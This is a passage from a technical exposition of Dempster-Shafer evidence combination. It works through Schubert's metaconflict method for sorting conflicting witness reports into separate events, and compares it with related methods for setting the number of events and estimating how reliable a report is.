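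Schubert demonstrates the method on a longer version of the burglary example. Somebody has burgled the baker's shop at One Baker Street. There are signs of a burglary across the street at number Two as well, although nobody has reported one. An experienced investigator gives this second burglary a probability of 0.4. Four witnesses provide these reports:

| Report | Action part | Event part | Strength |
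|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brown-haired, not an employee | number One | 0.8 |
| 2 | brown-haired, an employee | number One or Two | 0.7 |
| 3 | red-haired | number Two | 0.6 |
| 4 | brown-haired | number One or Two | 0.5 |

The witnesses behind reports 2 and 4 are anonymous and did not know that there might have been two burglaries. Report 4 is compatible with reports 1 and 2. All other pairs are contradictory.

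Consider first the hypothesis of one burglary, with all four reports in one group. The reliable witnesses are consistent in these cases:

- Witnesses 1, 2 and 3 are all unreliable: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. Witness 4 may be reliable or not.
- Of those three, only witness 1 is reliable: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096. Witness 4 may again be either.
- Of those three, only witness 2 is reliable: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056. Witness 4 may again be either.
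- Witness 3 is reliable and all the others are unreliable: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.018.

These probabilities sum to 0.194, so the conflict in the group is c₁ = 0.806. The domain conflict is 0.4, and

Mcf = 1 − 0.6 × 0.194 = 0.884.

With two groups, the domain conflict rises to 0.6. The best division puts reports 1 and 4 together and reports 2 and 3 together. The first pair does not conflict, and the second has a conflict of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This gives

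Mcf = 1 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.58 = 0.768.

The next table lists all seven ways of forming two groups, with the single group for comparison.

| One group | Other group | Conflict in one | Conflict in other | Mcf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.768 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.792 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.824 |
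| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.877 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 0.806 | none | 0.884 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.788 | 0.915 |

On the logarithmic scale, assuming two burglaries instead of one increases the weight from the prior by 0.405, from 0.511 to 0.916. But the best division of the reports into two groups reduces the weight of conflict within groups by 1.095, from 1.640 to 0.545. With these reports, that division would still be best at any prior for the second burglary above about 0.25.

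The event parts then show which group concerns which shop, because report 1 specifies number One and report 3 specifies number Two. The grouping greatly affects the conclusions. Combining all four reports gives a belief of 0.096/0.194 = 0.495 that a brown-haired outsider committed the burglary at number One, while the group with reports 1 and 4 gives 0.8. For number Two, the belief is 0.483 in a brown-haired employee and 0.310 in a red-haired man, so it remains fairly uncertain who committed that burglary.

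The best grouping is sensitive to the strengths assigned to the reports. Reports 1 and 2 contradict each other most strongly, so the better groupings separate them. Report 3 contradicts both, and it is grouped with report 2 only because report 2 is weaker than report 1 (0.7 against 0.8). If the strength of report 1 were 0.65, its conflict with report 3 would fall to 0.39. The best grouping would then put reports 1 and 3 together, with a metaconflict of 0.756, although one specifies number One and the other number Two.

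This can happen because the calculation applies a witness's strength to the shop as well as to the description, so an unreliable witness may be wrong about both. If the investigator knows which shop each witness was watching and doubts only the descriptions, the conflict between reports 1 and 3 should be 1. But this would make the single group impossible, and a witness who saw a suspicious-looking man at number Two would then have proved that a second burglary took place. To avoid both results, the investigator would need to represent separately the doubts about the description, the shop and whether there was a burglary there.

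### Plausibility is not probability

The grouping with the lowest metaconflict is the most plausible one. Schubert calls it the most probable, which is too strong, because the plausibilities of the eight groupings in the table, each 1 − Mcf, sum to 1.32 and so cannot be probabilities.

The plausibilities add up to more than 1 because the prior mass of 0.4 on two burglaries counts in full for each of the seven ways of forming two groups. This is normal for plausibility, just as mass on "brown or red" counts in full for brown and for red. A Bayesian would have to divide the 0.4 among the seven groupings, which would give each 0.057 if the shares were equal. Multiplying by the probability of no contradiction then gives the best division a weight of 0.057 × 0.58 = 0.033, compared with 0.6 × 0.194 = 0.116 for the single group.

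The single group would therefore be the most probable grouping by a wide margin. Two burglaries would still be more probable than one, because the seven divisions have a combined weight of 0.172. Dividing the prior equally is an assumption, and the event parts give reasons to reject some of the divisions. But the ranking by metaconflict clearly depends on not dividing the prior. To judge how likely a grouping is, an investigator needs a prior over groupings, which the number of events alone does not provide.

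### Searching one move at a time

With four reports, anyone can check every grouping. The number grows quickly, however. Thirteen reports can form four groups in 2,532,530 ways, and 63 reports can form six groups in roughly 10⁴⁶ ways. Schubert therefore uses a search that improves one grouping step by step:

1. Start with the number of groups that has the most prior mass, and divide the reports into that many groups in any way.
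2. For every report, calculate how the metaconflict would change if the report moved to another group. Make the single move that lowers it most.
3. Repeat step 2 until no single move lowers the metaconflict.
4. Rule out the numbers of groups that cannot give a better result, which two theorems make possible without examining their groupings.
5. Take the remaining number with the most prior mass. Start from the last grouping, move the most conflicting reports into new groups of their own, and return to step 2.
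6. When no numbers remain, choose the grouping with the lowest metaconflict found.

Each possible move is fairly cheap to assess, because it changes only two groups. Let ρ be the conflict between a report and the combined, normalised result of the other reports in a group. Moving the report from group i to group j multiplies 1 − Mcf by

(1 − ρⱼ)/(1 − ρᵢ).

The move is worthwhile if ρⱼ is smaller than ρᵢ, that is, if the report conflicts less with its new group than with its old one.

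In the burglary case, the search starts with one group because one burglary has the most prior mass. With only one group, no report can be moved, so the metaconflict stays at 0.884. Three or four groups are impossible under the prior, which leaves two. The conflict of each report with the other three is 0.604 for report 1, 0.578 for report 2, 0.559 for report 3 and 0.085 for report 4. The search moves report 1 into a new group, which lowers the metaconflict to 0.804.

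Three moves are now possible. Report 1 must stay where it is, since moving it would empty its group.

| Report to move | ρ in its present group | ρ with report 1 | Factor for 1 − Mcf | New Mcf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.06 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.768 |

The search moves report 4 into the same group as report 1. Moving any one report after that would raise the metaconflict, so the search stops with the best grouping in the earlier table.

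### When the search stops too early

The search succeeds here partly because of where it begins. If it began with reports 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, the metaconflict would be 0.792. Each of the four possible moves would raise it, to 0.804, 0.816, 0.824 or 0.915, so the search would stop there even though a better grouping exists.

Reports 3 and 4 would have to change places to reach that grouping. Moving report 3 first raises the metaconflict to 0.804, and moving report 4 first raises it to 0.816. The search rejects both moves because it never accepts a temporary increase. It has reached a *local minimum*, a grouping that no single move can improve. The method is not guaranteed to find the *global minimum*, the grouping with the lowest metaconflict of all. Schubert calls this an obvious drawback.

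An investigator can reduce the risk by running the search from several starting points and keeping the best result. Schubert tested this in *Fast Dempster-Shafer Clustering Using a Neural Network Structure* on artificial problems with a known solution. Each problem had a frame of n answers and one report, a simple support function, for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of answers. The task was to divide the reports into n groups. A grouping without conflict always exists, because one group can contain every report whose set includes the first answer, another every remaining report whose set includes the second, and so on.

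| Groups | Reports | Mean Mcf over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.097 |

Repeated starts worked well, since the best of the ten runs reached a metaconflict of 0 at every size in the table. The average run, however, became noticeably worse at 63 reports, and computing time grew exponentially with the number of reports. From 63 reports onwards, a neural network that used only conflicts between pairs was much faster, but its average metaconflict was higher.

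These problems are easier than real ones in an important respect, because an investigator who reaches a metaconflict of 0 knows that no grouping can do better. The burglary reports have no grouping with a metaconflict of 0, and neither will most files that contain mistaken sightings. If ten runs all end at 0.768, the investigator cannot tell from that number alone whether an eleventh run would find a lower one.

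### When the lowest metaconflict gives a doubtful match

Finding the global minimum does not guarantee the right grouping either. *On the Blackman's Association Problem* extends its target-matching example to two observations and two targets. As before, target A's record divides its mass equally between two types, while target B's puts 0.1 on each and leaves 0.8 undecided. One new observation is identical to A's record and the other to B's.

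Matching each observation to the identical record gives conflicts of 0.5 and 0.02. The prior on the number of targets is the same for both matchings, so we can ignore it, and the metaconflict is 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51. Exchanging the observations gives a conflict of 0.1 in each group and a metaconflict of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The method therefore selects the exchange, which is wrong according to the paper.

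A better search would not change this result, because the exchange has the lower metaconflict. A less committed record conflicts less with almost any observation, so minimising the metaconflict tends to favour it. Even so, the paper's preferred match is not obviously correct, because an observation that supports both types equally does not indicate the type of its target, and many different targets could produce the same masses.

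## How many events there are

Conflict alone never gives a reason to put two reports in the same group, because removing a report from a group never increases the group's conflict. For every choice of one set from each report, Dempster's rule multiplies the sets' masses. If c is the group's conflict, 1 − c is the sum of the products for which the sets all share an answer. Sets that share an answer still share it when one of them is removed, so removing a report raises 1 − c or leaves it the same.

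The same reasoning covers splitting a group in two. Every combination without a contradiction in the whole group is also free of contradiction in each part, so

(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) ≥ 1 − c.

The conflict within groups is lowest, at 0, when every report is assigned its own event, because no group then contains two reports that could conflict.

Conflict can reach 0 before every report has its own group. For Schubert's four burglary reports, the probability of no contradiction is 0.194 with one group and at most 0.58 with two. With three groups it is 1, because report 4, which contains only the detail that the burglar was brown-haired, can join report 1 or report 2 without conflict. A method that used only conflict would therefore find at least three burglaries, although the street has only two bakers' shops.

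### What the prior decides

The metaconflict prevents this because the plausibility of a grouping also depends on the prior for its number of events. If p is the prior for two burglaries and 1 − p the prior for one, two burglaries win when

0.58p > 0.194(1 − p), so p > 0.194/0.774 = 0.25.

The investigator's 0.4 is above this value, but a colleague who assigned only 0.2 to the signs at number Two would conclude from the same four reports that there was one burglary. The next table gives the plausibility of the best grouping under several priors.

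| Prior on one, two and three burglaries | One group | Two groups | Three groups | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.155 | 0.116 | 0 | one |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.116 | 0.232 | 0 | two |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.290 | 0.300 | three |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.097 | 0.174 | 0.200 | three |

In the last row, the method selects three burglaries, although the investigator considered that number the least likely. With an even prior of 0.25 on each number from one to four, the best groupings into three and four groups tie for first. An investigator who chose an even prior to avoid expressing an opinion would therefore in effect have chosen the largest numbers.

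Schubert uses this preference for more groups to shorten the search. By the first of two theorems, if a number of events smaller than r has less prior mass than r, its best grouping has a higher metaconflict than the best grouping into r groups. The proof starts with the best grouping into the smaller number of groups and moves one report at a time into a new group until there are r groups. These moves never raise the conflict within groups, and the domain conflict is lower at the end. Under the prior in the third row, the investigator can therefore ignore the possibility of a single burglary without calculating anything.

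The second theorem can rule out larger numbers too. The domain conflict for j groups is 1 − pⱼ, and no grouping into j groups can have a lower metaconflict. Once the search has found a grouping with a metaconflict below 1 − pⱼ, it can skip j. If the prior were 0.9 for one burglary and 0.1 for two, the single group would have a metaconflict of 1 − 0.9 × 0.194 = 0.825. This is below 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so no division into two groups could do better.

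### When a grouping is stable

Schubert's third theorem gives a condition under which no report would leave its group to form a new one. As before, ρ is the conflict between a report and the combined result of the others in its group. Moving the report into a new group removes that conflict but changes the number of groups from r to r + 1, which multiplies the plausibility of the grouping by

(pᵣ₊₁/pᵣ) / (1 − ρ).

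The report should stay if this factor is below 1, which means that

ρ < 1 − pᵣ₊₁/pᵣ.

The grouping is stable if this holds for every report that shares a group. The prior therefore limits how much each report may conflict with its group. With prior probabilities of 0.6 for one burglary and 0.4 for two, the limit is 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.33. With all the reports in one group, reports 1, 2 and 3 have ρ between 0.55 and 0.61, so the group is unstable. After the best division into two groups, the limit is 1, because the prior does not allow a third burglary. If it did, reports 2 and 3, whose conflict is 0.42, would separate once p₃ exceeded 0.58p₂.

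A stable grouping is not always the best one. Suppose two witnesses say "brown" and two say "red", each with strength 0.8, and the prior is 0.8 for one event and 0.2 for two. Putting all four witnesses in one group gives a plausibility of 0.8 × 0.0784 = 0.063. Moving any one witness to a second group lowers it to 0.2 × 0.232 = 0.046, so the single group is stable. But moving both "brown" witnesses to a second group raises it to 0.2. Schubert's search would still find this division, because the second theorem does not rule out two groups here.

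A fourth theorem covers a new report that conflicts so strongly with every group that it gets a group of its own. The best grouping of the older reports then stays the same, provided the prior allows another event. Suppose a fifth witness says with strength 0.99 that the burglar was fair-haired, and the prior still allows at most two burglaries. Because of that limit, the most plausible grouping now puts the new report in one group and all four older reports in the other, even though the older reports were better split between two groups. This grouping has a plausibility of 0.4 × 0.194 = 0.078.

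### Letting the reports update the prior

Since so much depends on the prior, it would help if we could use the reports to correct it. *Finding a Posterior Domain Probability Distribution by Specifying Nonspecific Evidence* (Schubert, 1995) proposes a way to do this. It treats each report as supporting the existence of its group to the degree that the report supports anything at all. For example, a witness who describes a burglar also provides evidence that there was a burglary.

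For the burglary example, let group A contain reports 2 and 3, and group B reports 1 and 4. The calculation has five steps:

1. Weaken each report for any sign that it is false, and then separately for each group according to how doubtful its place there is. All four reports count towards both groups, but with different strengths. Report 1 keeps a strength of 0.586 in group B and only 0.078 in group A.
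2. Combine the weakened reports for each group. Whatever mass is not on the whole frame supports the existence of that group. This gives 0.489 for A and 0.727 for B.
3. Reduce this support if there is evidence against every report's membership of the group, since the group might then be empty. The support for A falls slightly, to 0.481, and the support for B does not change.
4. Combine the support for the two groups. The product 0.481 × 0.727 = 0.349 supports "at least two burglaries". A further 0.509 supports only one of the groups, so it goes to "at least one burglary", and the remaining 0.142 is undecided.
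5. Combine this result with the prior. "At least two" contradicts the prior mass on one burglary, so the conflict is 0.6 × 0.349 = 0.210. Two burglaries receive 0.4/0.790 = 0.506, and one receives 0.494.

The reports raise the probability of a second burglary from 0.4 to 0.506, which makes two burglaries slightly more likely than one. Schubert also concludes that two events are slightly preferable.

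The prior still matters a great deal. With a prior of 0.3, the same steps would give 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.349) = 0.40 for two burglaries, so one burglary would remain more likely. Yet the metaconflict favors two groups at any prior above 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.39, the investigator would sort the reports into two burglaries and then calculate that there was probably only one.

A more serious weakness is that the support always has the form "at least so many events". Such a statement never contradicts a larger number, so the update can only move probability towards more events. It can do so even without any conflict. Suppose four witnesses all say "brown" with strength 0.8, and the prior is 0.4 for one event and 0.6 for two. Minimising metaconflict then produces two groups because of the prior alone. Let each contain two witnesses. Every report fits both groups equally well, so the method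 halves its strength to 0.4 in each. The support for each group is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.870, and the support for both is 0.870² = 0.758. The posterior for two events is

0.6/(1 − 0.4 × 0.758) = 0.86.

Four matching descriptions raise the probability of two burglars from 0.6 to 0.86, although nothing in them suggests a second burglar. The calculation treats evidence that something happened as support for both groups, and the groups came from the prior.

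Schubert's *Simultaneous Dempster-Shafer clustering and gradual determination of number of clusters* builds a similar update into a neural network that sorts the reports and determines the number of groups at the same time. Schubert writes that without a prior there is "nothing to hold the clustering together". The trials used a prior proportional to p²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ for r groups, where p is a constant, so each additional group multiplies the prior by p². By the stability condition, the limit on ρ is then 1 − p² for any number of groups.

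The test had 31 reports that could form five groups without conflict, and the network allowed up to six. In one run, the preferred number of groups fell from six to five and then four, but returned to five after about 23 of the 62 iterations because the conflict within four groups had become too large. Over ten runs, the network settled on five groups in four runs, six groups in five runs and four groups in one run. Schubert attributes the sixth group to poor sorting, which left conflict that the network then removed by adding a group. A mistake in the search can therefore look like an additional event, even with a prior that favours fewer groups. The run with four groups was possible because some of the randomly chosen strengths were close to 0, so putting contradictory reports together produced little conflict.

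### Stopping when the conflict is tolerable

An investigator can also skip the prior and stop adding groups once the remaining conflict is acceptable. Smets describes this approach for the failed machine, where sensors 1 and 2 point to component 1 (strengths 0.7 and 0.8) and sensors 3 and 4 point to component 2 (strengths 0.6 and 0.9).

If only one component has failed, all four sensors must be reporting on it. Their reports can be combined without contradiction only if sensors 1 and 2 are both unreliable (probability 0.06) or sensors 3 and 4 are both unreliable (probability 0.04). Both pairs are unreliable with probability 0.0024, so the conflict is 1 − (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.0024) = 0.90. Smets compares this with the result for every division of the sensors into two groups. The table gives Smets's sums and, in the last column, the values that the metaconflict would use.

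| Groups | Conflict in first | Conflict in second | Sum | Probability of a contradiction in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
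| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.81 |

Smets chooses the division without conflict, which leaves no reason to add a third group.

This example is unusually easy because one division removes all the conflict. Real reports often contain internal contradictions that no grouping can remove. Smets therefore sets the level of "tolerable contradiction" from the conflict already inside the reports, which the investigator finds by decomposing them into simple support functions. For example, the two identical compound reports discussed earlier, each built from a "brown" witness and a "red" witness, have a conflict of 0.166 with each other, but each already contains a conflict of 0.32. An investigator who insisted on zero conflict would assign them to different burglaries, while one who tolerated 0.32 would keep them together.

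Ayoun and Smets also use conflict to find the number of submarines in their example. Their method needs no prior opinion about that number, which is attractive when nobody has a good basis for one.

But the rule depends on contradictions inside individual reports, and simple support functions have none, so the tolerable level is 0. The four burglary reports are all simple support functions, so the rule would require three burglaries, with report 4 joining either report 1 or report 2. Any mistaken witness whose report contradicts the others would add an event, even though strengths below 1 already allow for mistaken witnesses. The mass on the whole frame represents the uncertainty about each witness, and a measure of internal contradiction doesn't include it.

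The tolerable level of conflict can also come from an experiment. Schubert's *Managing Inconsistent Intelligence* describes one in which the investigator collects reports when only one event is known to be taking place and uses the conflict among them as the threshold. Schubert learned from Smets that a European defence company had used this approach.

Schubert's system applies the threshold to a continuous flow of reports. It sorts them twice in parallel, once with the same number of groups as last time and once with one group fewer. If every group in the smaller grouping has a conflict below the threshold, the system adopts that grouping. Otherwise it keeps the current number, and adds a group for the next round if any group's conflict has risen above the threshold. Unlike conflict minimisation alone, this procedure can merge events as well as split them.

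The threshold accounts for witnesses' ordinary mistakes, because these also occur in the experiment. But it is valid only for groups of a similar size, because conflict grows with the number of reports even if the share of mistaken witnesses stays the same. Dividing the weight of conflict by the number of reports can give a better threshold. In the earlier example where one witness in five says "red", the result is about 0.14 for both ten and twenty reports.

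### Comparing the approaches

The burglary reports lead to different numbers of events under each approach.

| Approach | Required input | Burglaries found | Effect of a wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest metaconflict | prior on the number of events | two with a prior of 0.4, one below 0.25 | the number may change directly with the prior |
| Updated prior | the same prior, and a grouping | two, with probability 0.506 | too many groups can seem to confirm themselves |
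| Tolerance from the reports | contradictions inside each report | three | mistaken witnesses become new events |
| Threshold from an experiment | reports about one known event | one above 0.81, two from 0.42 to 0.81, three below 0.42 | a low threshold splits events and a high one merges them |

An experimental threshold has the advantage that the investigator can check it. A navy could send out one of its own submarines and record how much its sensors' reports conflict. It would be much harder to reproduce the conditions under which frightened civilians report periscopes, and there is no such experiment for the witnesses at Baker Street.

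There the prior is an opinion, and its effect on the result is easy to calculate. The investigator can report that the grouping supports two burglaries if the signs at number Two deserve a weight above 0.25, and one if they deserve less, rather than reporting only that there were two. A detective who knows the shop can then judge the signs without accepting the original 0.4.

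## Telling a false report from a misplaced one

Even assuming two burglaries, the best grouping puts reports 2 and 3 together with a conflict of 0.42. They conflict because one describes a brown-haired employee and the other a red-haired man. One of these witnesses may be wrong, but both may be right if one of them saw the burglar at number One or a third burglar.

The conflict is 0.42 in every case because Dempster's rule calculates it from the masses alone. But an investigator should weaken a false report in every group and move a misplaced report to its proper group at full strength.

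Pichon, Destercke and Burger separate a source's relevance from its truthfulness in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*. A misplaced report is truthful but irrelevant to the question its group is meant to answer, so its mass for that question goes to the whole frame, as an unreliable witness's does. Whether a report is false or misplaced therefore makes no difference at number Two, but it matters at the other shop, where only a misplaced report is still good evidence.

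### A fall in conflict as evidence

In 1996 Schubert proposed a way to find reports that may be false. It starts by reading the conflict c in a group as support for the statement that at least one report does not belong there. Now take one report out, so that the conflict falls to c*. The remaining c* supports the statement that at least one of the other reports does not belong. Let x be the support for the statement that the removed report does not belong. The belief that something is out of place should be the same before and after the removal, so

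c = c* + x(1 − c*)

x = (c − c*)/(1 − c*).

This x equals ρ, the report's conflict with the rest of its group.

The same reasoning applies to a group the report might join. If adding the report raises that group's conflict from c to c*, the support against the report belonging there is (c* − c)/(1 − c). For example, moving report 1 into the group with reports 2 and 3 would raise the conflict from 0.42 to 0.788, so the support against it belonging there is 0.368/0.58 = 0.634.

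The report could also form a new group, and only the prior on the number of events counts against this. Here a third group would raise the domain conflict from 0.6 to 1, so the degree of belief that the report does not form a new group is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 1, which rules out a new group completely.

### The degree of falsity

Schubert then combines all the support against a report's membership with Dempster's rule. The product of these numbers supports the statement that the report belongs to no existing group and cannot form a new one. Every report must belong somewhere, so this statement is impossible. Schubert interprets its support as support for the report being false, and calls it the *degree of falsity*. For reports 2 and 3 it is

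report 2: 0.42 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.2352

report 3: 0.42 × 0.54 × 1 = 0.2268.

Normalisation removes the impossible statement. The *plausibility of membership* in a group is therefore (1 − support against that group) / (1 − degree of falsity). As before, group A contains reports 2 and 3, and group B contains reports 1 and 4.

| Report | Support against A | Support against B | Degree of falsity | Plausibility of A | Plausibility of B |
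|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0 | 0 | 0.366 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.2352 | 0.758 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.2268 | 0.750 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0 | 0 | 0.845 | 1 |

Reports 1 and 4 fit group B without conflict, so nothing suggests that they are false. Schubert discounts reports 2 and 3 by multiplying the mass each assigns by its reliability, which is 1 minus its degree of falsity. The mass that report 2 puts on a brown-haired employee falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7648 = 0.5354, and the mass that report 3 puts on a red-haired man falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.7732 = 0.4639. The remaining mass, 0.4646 and 0.5361 respectively, goes to the whole frame.

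Both reports lose almost the same share of their strength, even though perhaps only one is wrong. Weakening both is a reasonable precaution, but it does not identify the mistaken witness.

The multiplication is harder to justify, because it treats the support against each group as independent. For report 2, the support is 0.7 × 0.6 against group A and 0.7 × 0.8 against group B. Both contain the 0.7 probability that the second witness is reliable, so multiplying them counts it twice. The probability that this witness is reliable and contradicts a reliable witness in each group is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. For report 3, the corresponding probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378, where 0.9 is the probability that at least one witness in group B is reliable. On this calculation, report 3 looks more doubtful than report 2, which reverses Schubert's order.

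### Using a report in more than one group

Report 2 could plausibly belong to either group, so Schubert uses it in both, after a further discount. Its credibility in a group is

(plausibility of that group)² / (sum of the plausibilities of all groups).

Report 2 has a credibility of 0.431 in group A and 0.248 in group B, which leaves it with strengths of 0.231 and 0.133.

When Schubert combines the four weakened reports in each group, the conclusions become weaker. The belief in a brown-haired employee at number Two falls from 0.483 to 0.190, and the belief in a brown-haired outsider at number One from 0.8 to 0.530. Schubert argues that the earlier figures were overconfident because they were calculated as if the best grouping were certain.

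The criticism is fair, but the correction probably weakens report 1 too much. Nothing counts against placing the report in group B, yet its strength there falls from 0.8 to 0.586 because it has a plausibility of 0.366 of belonging to group A. Much of that plausibility comes from the 0.2 probability that the first witness is unreliable, which the 0.8 already takes into account.

### Why Schubert forbids regrouping

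Schubert gives two reasons not to sort the reports again after discounting them. A second degree of falsity would come from the same reports as the first, so the two would not be independent, and applying both would count the same evidence twice. Discounting also reduces the conflict between reports about different events, which makes it easier to put them in one group by mistake.

The burglary reports show the second effect. With the discounted strengths, the probability of no contradiction rises from 0.194 to 0.328 for a single group, and from 0.58 to 0.752 for the best division into two. The single group gains proportionally more. Two burglaries now have the lower metaconflict only if their prior exceeds

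0.328/(0.328 + 0.752) = 0.30,

whereas before discounting a prior of 0.25 was enough. An investigator with a prior of 0.28 would first sort the reports into two burglaries, then discount two of them for not fitting, and on regrouping conclude that there had been only one burglary.

### How the result depends on a ban on further events

The degrees of falsity for reports 2 and 3 include a factor of 1 because a third burglary was assumed to be impossible. More generally, this factor is 1 − p₃/p₂, where p₂ and p₃ are the prior probabilities of two and three burglaries and p₃ is not larger than p₂. With the same witnesses and statements, but a prior of 0.4 on one burglary, 0.4 on two and 0.2 on three, the factor is 0.5 and the degrees of falsity fall to 0.118 and 0.113. If three burglaries are as likely as two before considering the reports, the factor is 0 and so are both degrees of falsity.

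The ban can make accurate witnesses look unreliable. Suppose three burglars, one brown-haired, one red-haired and one fair-haired, each robbed a different shop. A different witness saw each burglar, and each report has strength 0.9, but the investigator is certain that there were exactly two burglaries. Any grouping must then put two reports together, with a conflict of 0.81. If the investigator pairs "brown" with "red", each of these reports has a conflict of 0.81 with the other and with "fair", so its degree of falsity is 0.81² = 0.656, and its strength falls from 0.9 to 0.31. The "fair" report is alone in its group, so its degree of falsity is 0. The three possible pairings are equally good, so chance determines which two accurate reports lose most of their strength.

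The degree of falsity therefore measures how badly a report fits the events the prior allows. It is evidence of falsity only if the investigator has good reason to believe the list of events is complete.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Many methods assume that all the reports concern one event. They cannot assign a contradictory report to a different event, so they can only treat the disagreement as evidence that some source is unreliable.

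Martin, Jousselme and Osswald (2008), in *Conflict measure for the discounting operation on belief functions*, estimate reliability from the distance between reports, without any training data or prior knowledge of the sources. They tested the approach on random mass functions and real radar data. In the version that Martin describes, the conflict of source j with the other M − 1 sources is its average Jousselme distance from them:

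Confⱼ = 1/(M − 1) · Σ d(mᵢ, mⱼ), over all i other than j.

The reliability used for discounting is

αⱼ = (1 − Confⱼ^λ)^(1/λ).

The usual value of λ is 1.5. Suppose four witnesses say "brown" and one says "red", each with strength 0.8. The distance between a "brown" report and the "red" report is 0.8. The dissenter's average distance from the other reports is therefore 0.8, while the average for each of the other witnesses is 0.2. The dissenter gets a reliability of 0.43 and the others get 0.94, so their strengths fall to 0.35 and 0.75.

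Schubert also adapted the degree of falsity to a single event, first in 2008 and then in a longer paper. With only one group and no possibility of a second event, it reduces to (c − c*)/(1 − c*). In *Conflict management in Dempster-Shafer theory using the degree of falsity* (2011), Schubert discounts each report in small steps, in proportion to its degree of falsity, until the remaining conflict is acceptable. For the five witnesses, the conflict is 0.799. Removing the "red" report eliminates the conflict, so that report has a degree of falsity of 0.799. Each "brown" report has a degree of falsity of only 0.025. Discounting every report once by its full degree of falsity would reduce the conflict to 0.16.

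The fall in conflict does not confirm that the "red" report was false. Discounting can never increase the conflict, so it would also have fallen if the investigator had discounted an accurate report. Schubert's earlier warning against counting the same evidence twice also applies, because every step uses the same five reports.

If the prior makes two burglaries as likely as one, the 1996 method puts the dissenter's report in a separate group and gives it a degree of falsity of 0 instead of 0.799. The higher value comes entirely from the assumption that all five witnesses saw the same man.

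### The search for singular sources

Klein and Colot (2011), in *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis*, look for *singular* sources, meaning those that differ significantly from the majority. They point out that a singular source may be faulty, or may have detected something that the others could not. Its report should be given less weight if the source is faulty, but the majority should not override it if the source was well placed.

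Their score should depend on the share of reports on each side, but not on the total number of reports. To derive it, they treat the overall conflict as a function of how strongly each report is discounted, and calculate how quickly the conflict falls when one discount increases. They do this with all the reports already heavily discounted. Contradictions between pairs then dominate the calculation, and those that need three or more reports become negligible. If at least one pair conflicts, the score is

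ξᵢ = (1/M) · Σ kᵢⱼ, over all j other than i,

where M is the number of reports and kᵢⱼ is the conflict between reports i and j. When every report has strength s and supports one of two contradictory answers, a report's score is s² times the share of reports on the other side.

Klein and Colot compared scores for files in which a quarter of the reports dissented. Their figures correspond to reports of strength 0.8.

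| Reports | Degree of falsity, dissenter | Degree of falsity, majority | ξ, dissenter | ξ, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

They expected the degree of falsity to become less sensitive with two or more dissenters, because removing one leaves the others to cause conflict. The fall in conflict from removing a dissenter shrinks from 0.79 with four reports to 0.16 with eight, but dividing by 1 − c* makes up for this. The larger problem is that the majority's score drops almost to 0 as the file grows, so the degree of falsity comes close to a majority vote. If eleven witnesses say "brown" and nine say "red", each with strength 0.8, the degree of falsity is 0.13 for each "brown" report and 0.79 for each "red" one. Two burglaries might produce just such a split, yet discounting would remove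 most of the evidence about one of them. The ξ scores would be much closer, at 0.29 and 0.35.

A strong report can also look false even when it agrees with the majority. In a random file of 20 reports, Klein and Colot found a degree of falsity of 0.67 for a report that put 0.92 on the most widely supported answer, and 0.62 for a weaker report that put 0.67 on a competing answer. Their own score reversed this order, with 0.20 for the first report and 0.22 for the second.

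In another test, they repeatedly removed the highest-scoring report from files of random reports until no conflict was left. With 40 reports, this took an average of 17.9 removals (almost half the file) using the degree of falsity, 19.9 using ξ and 35.6 using a distance measure like Martin's. With 80 reports, their program could no longer calculate the degree of falsity because the numbers became too small. Random reports have no true answer to check against, so the test measures how efficiently each score removes conflict, but not whether it finds mistaken reports.

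### What Dempster's rule already infers

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, take reliability as an input instead of estimating it from the disagreement. Suppose n sources support a hypothesis and m sources deny it. Each is reliable with probability s, and nobody knows how an unreliable source behaves. With u = 1 − s and no prior opinion, the belief and plausibility of the hypothesis are

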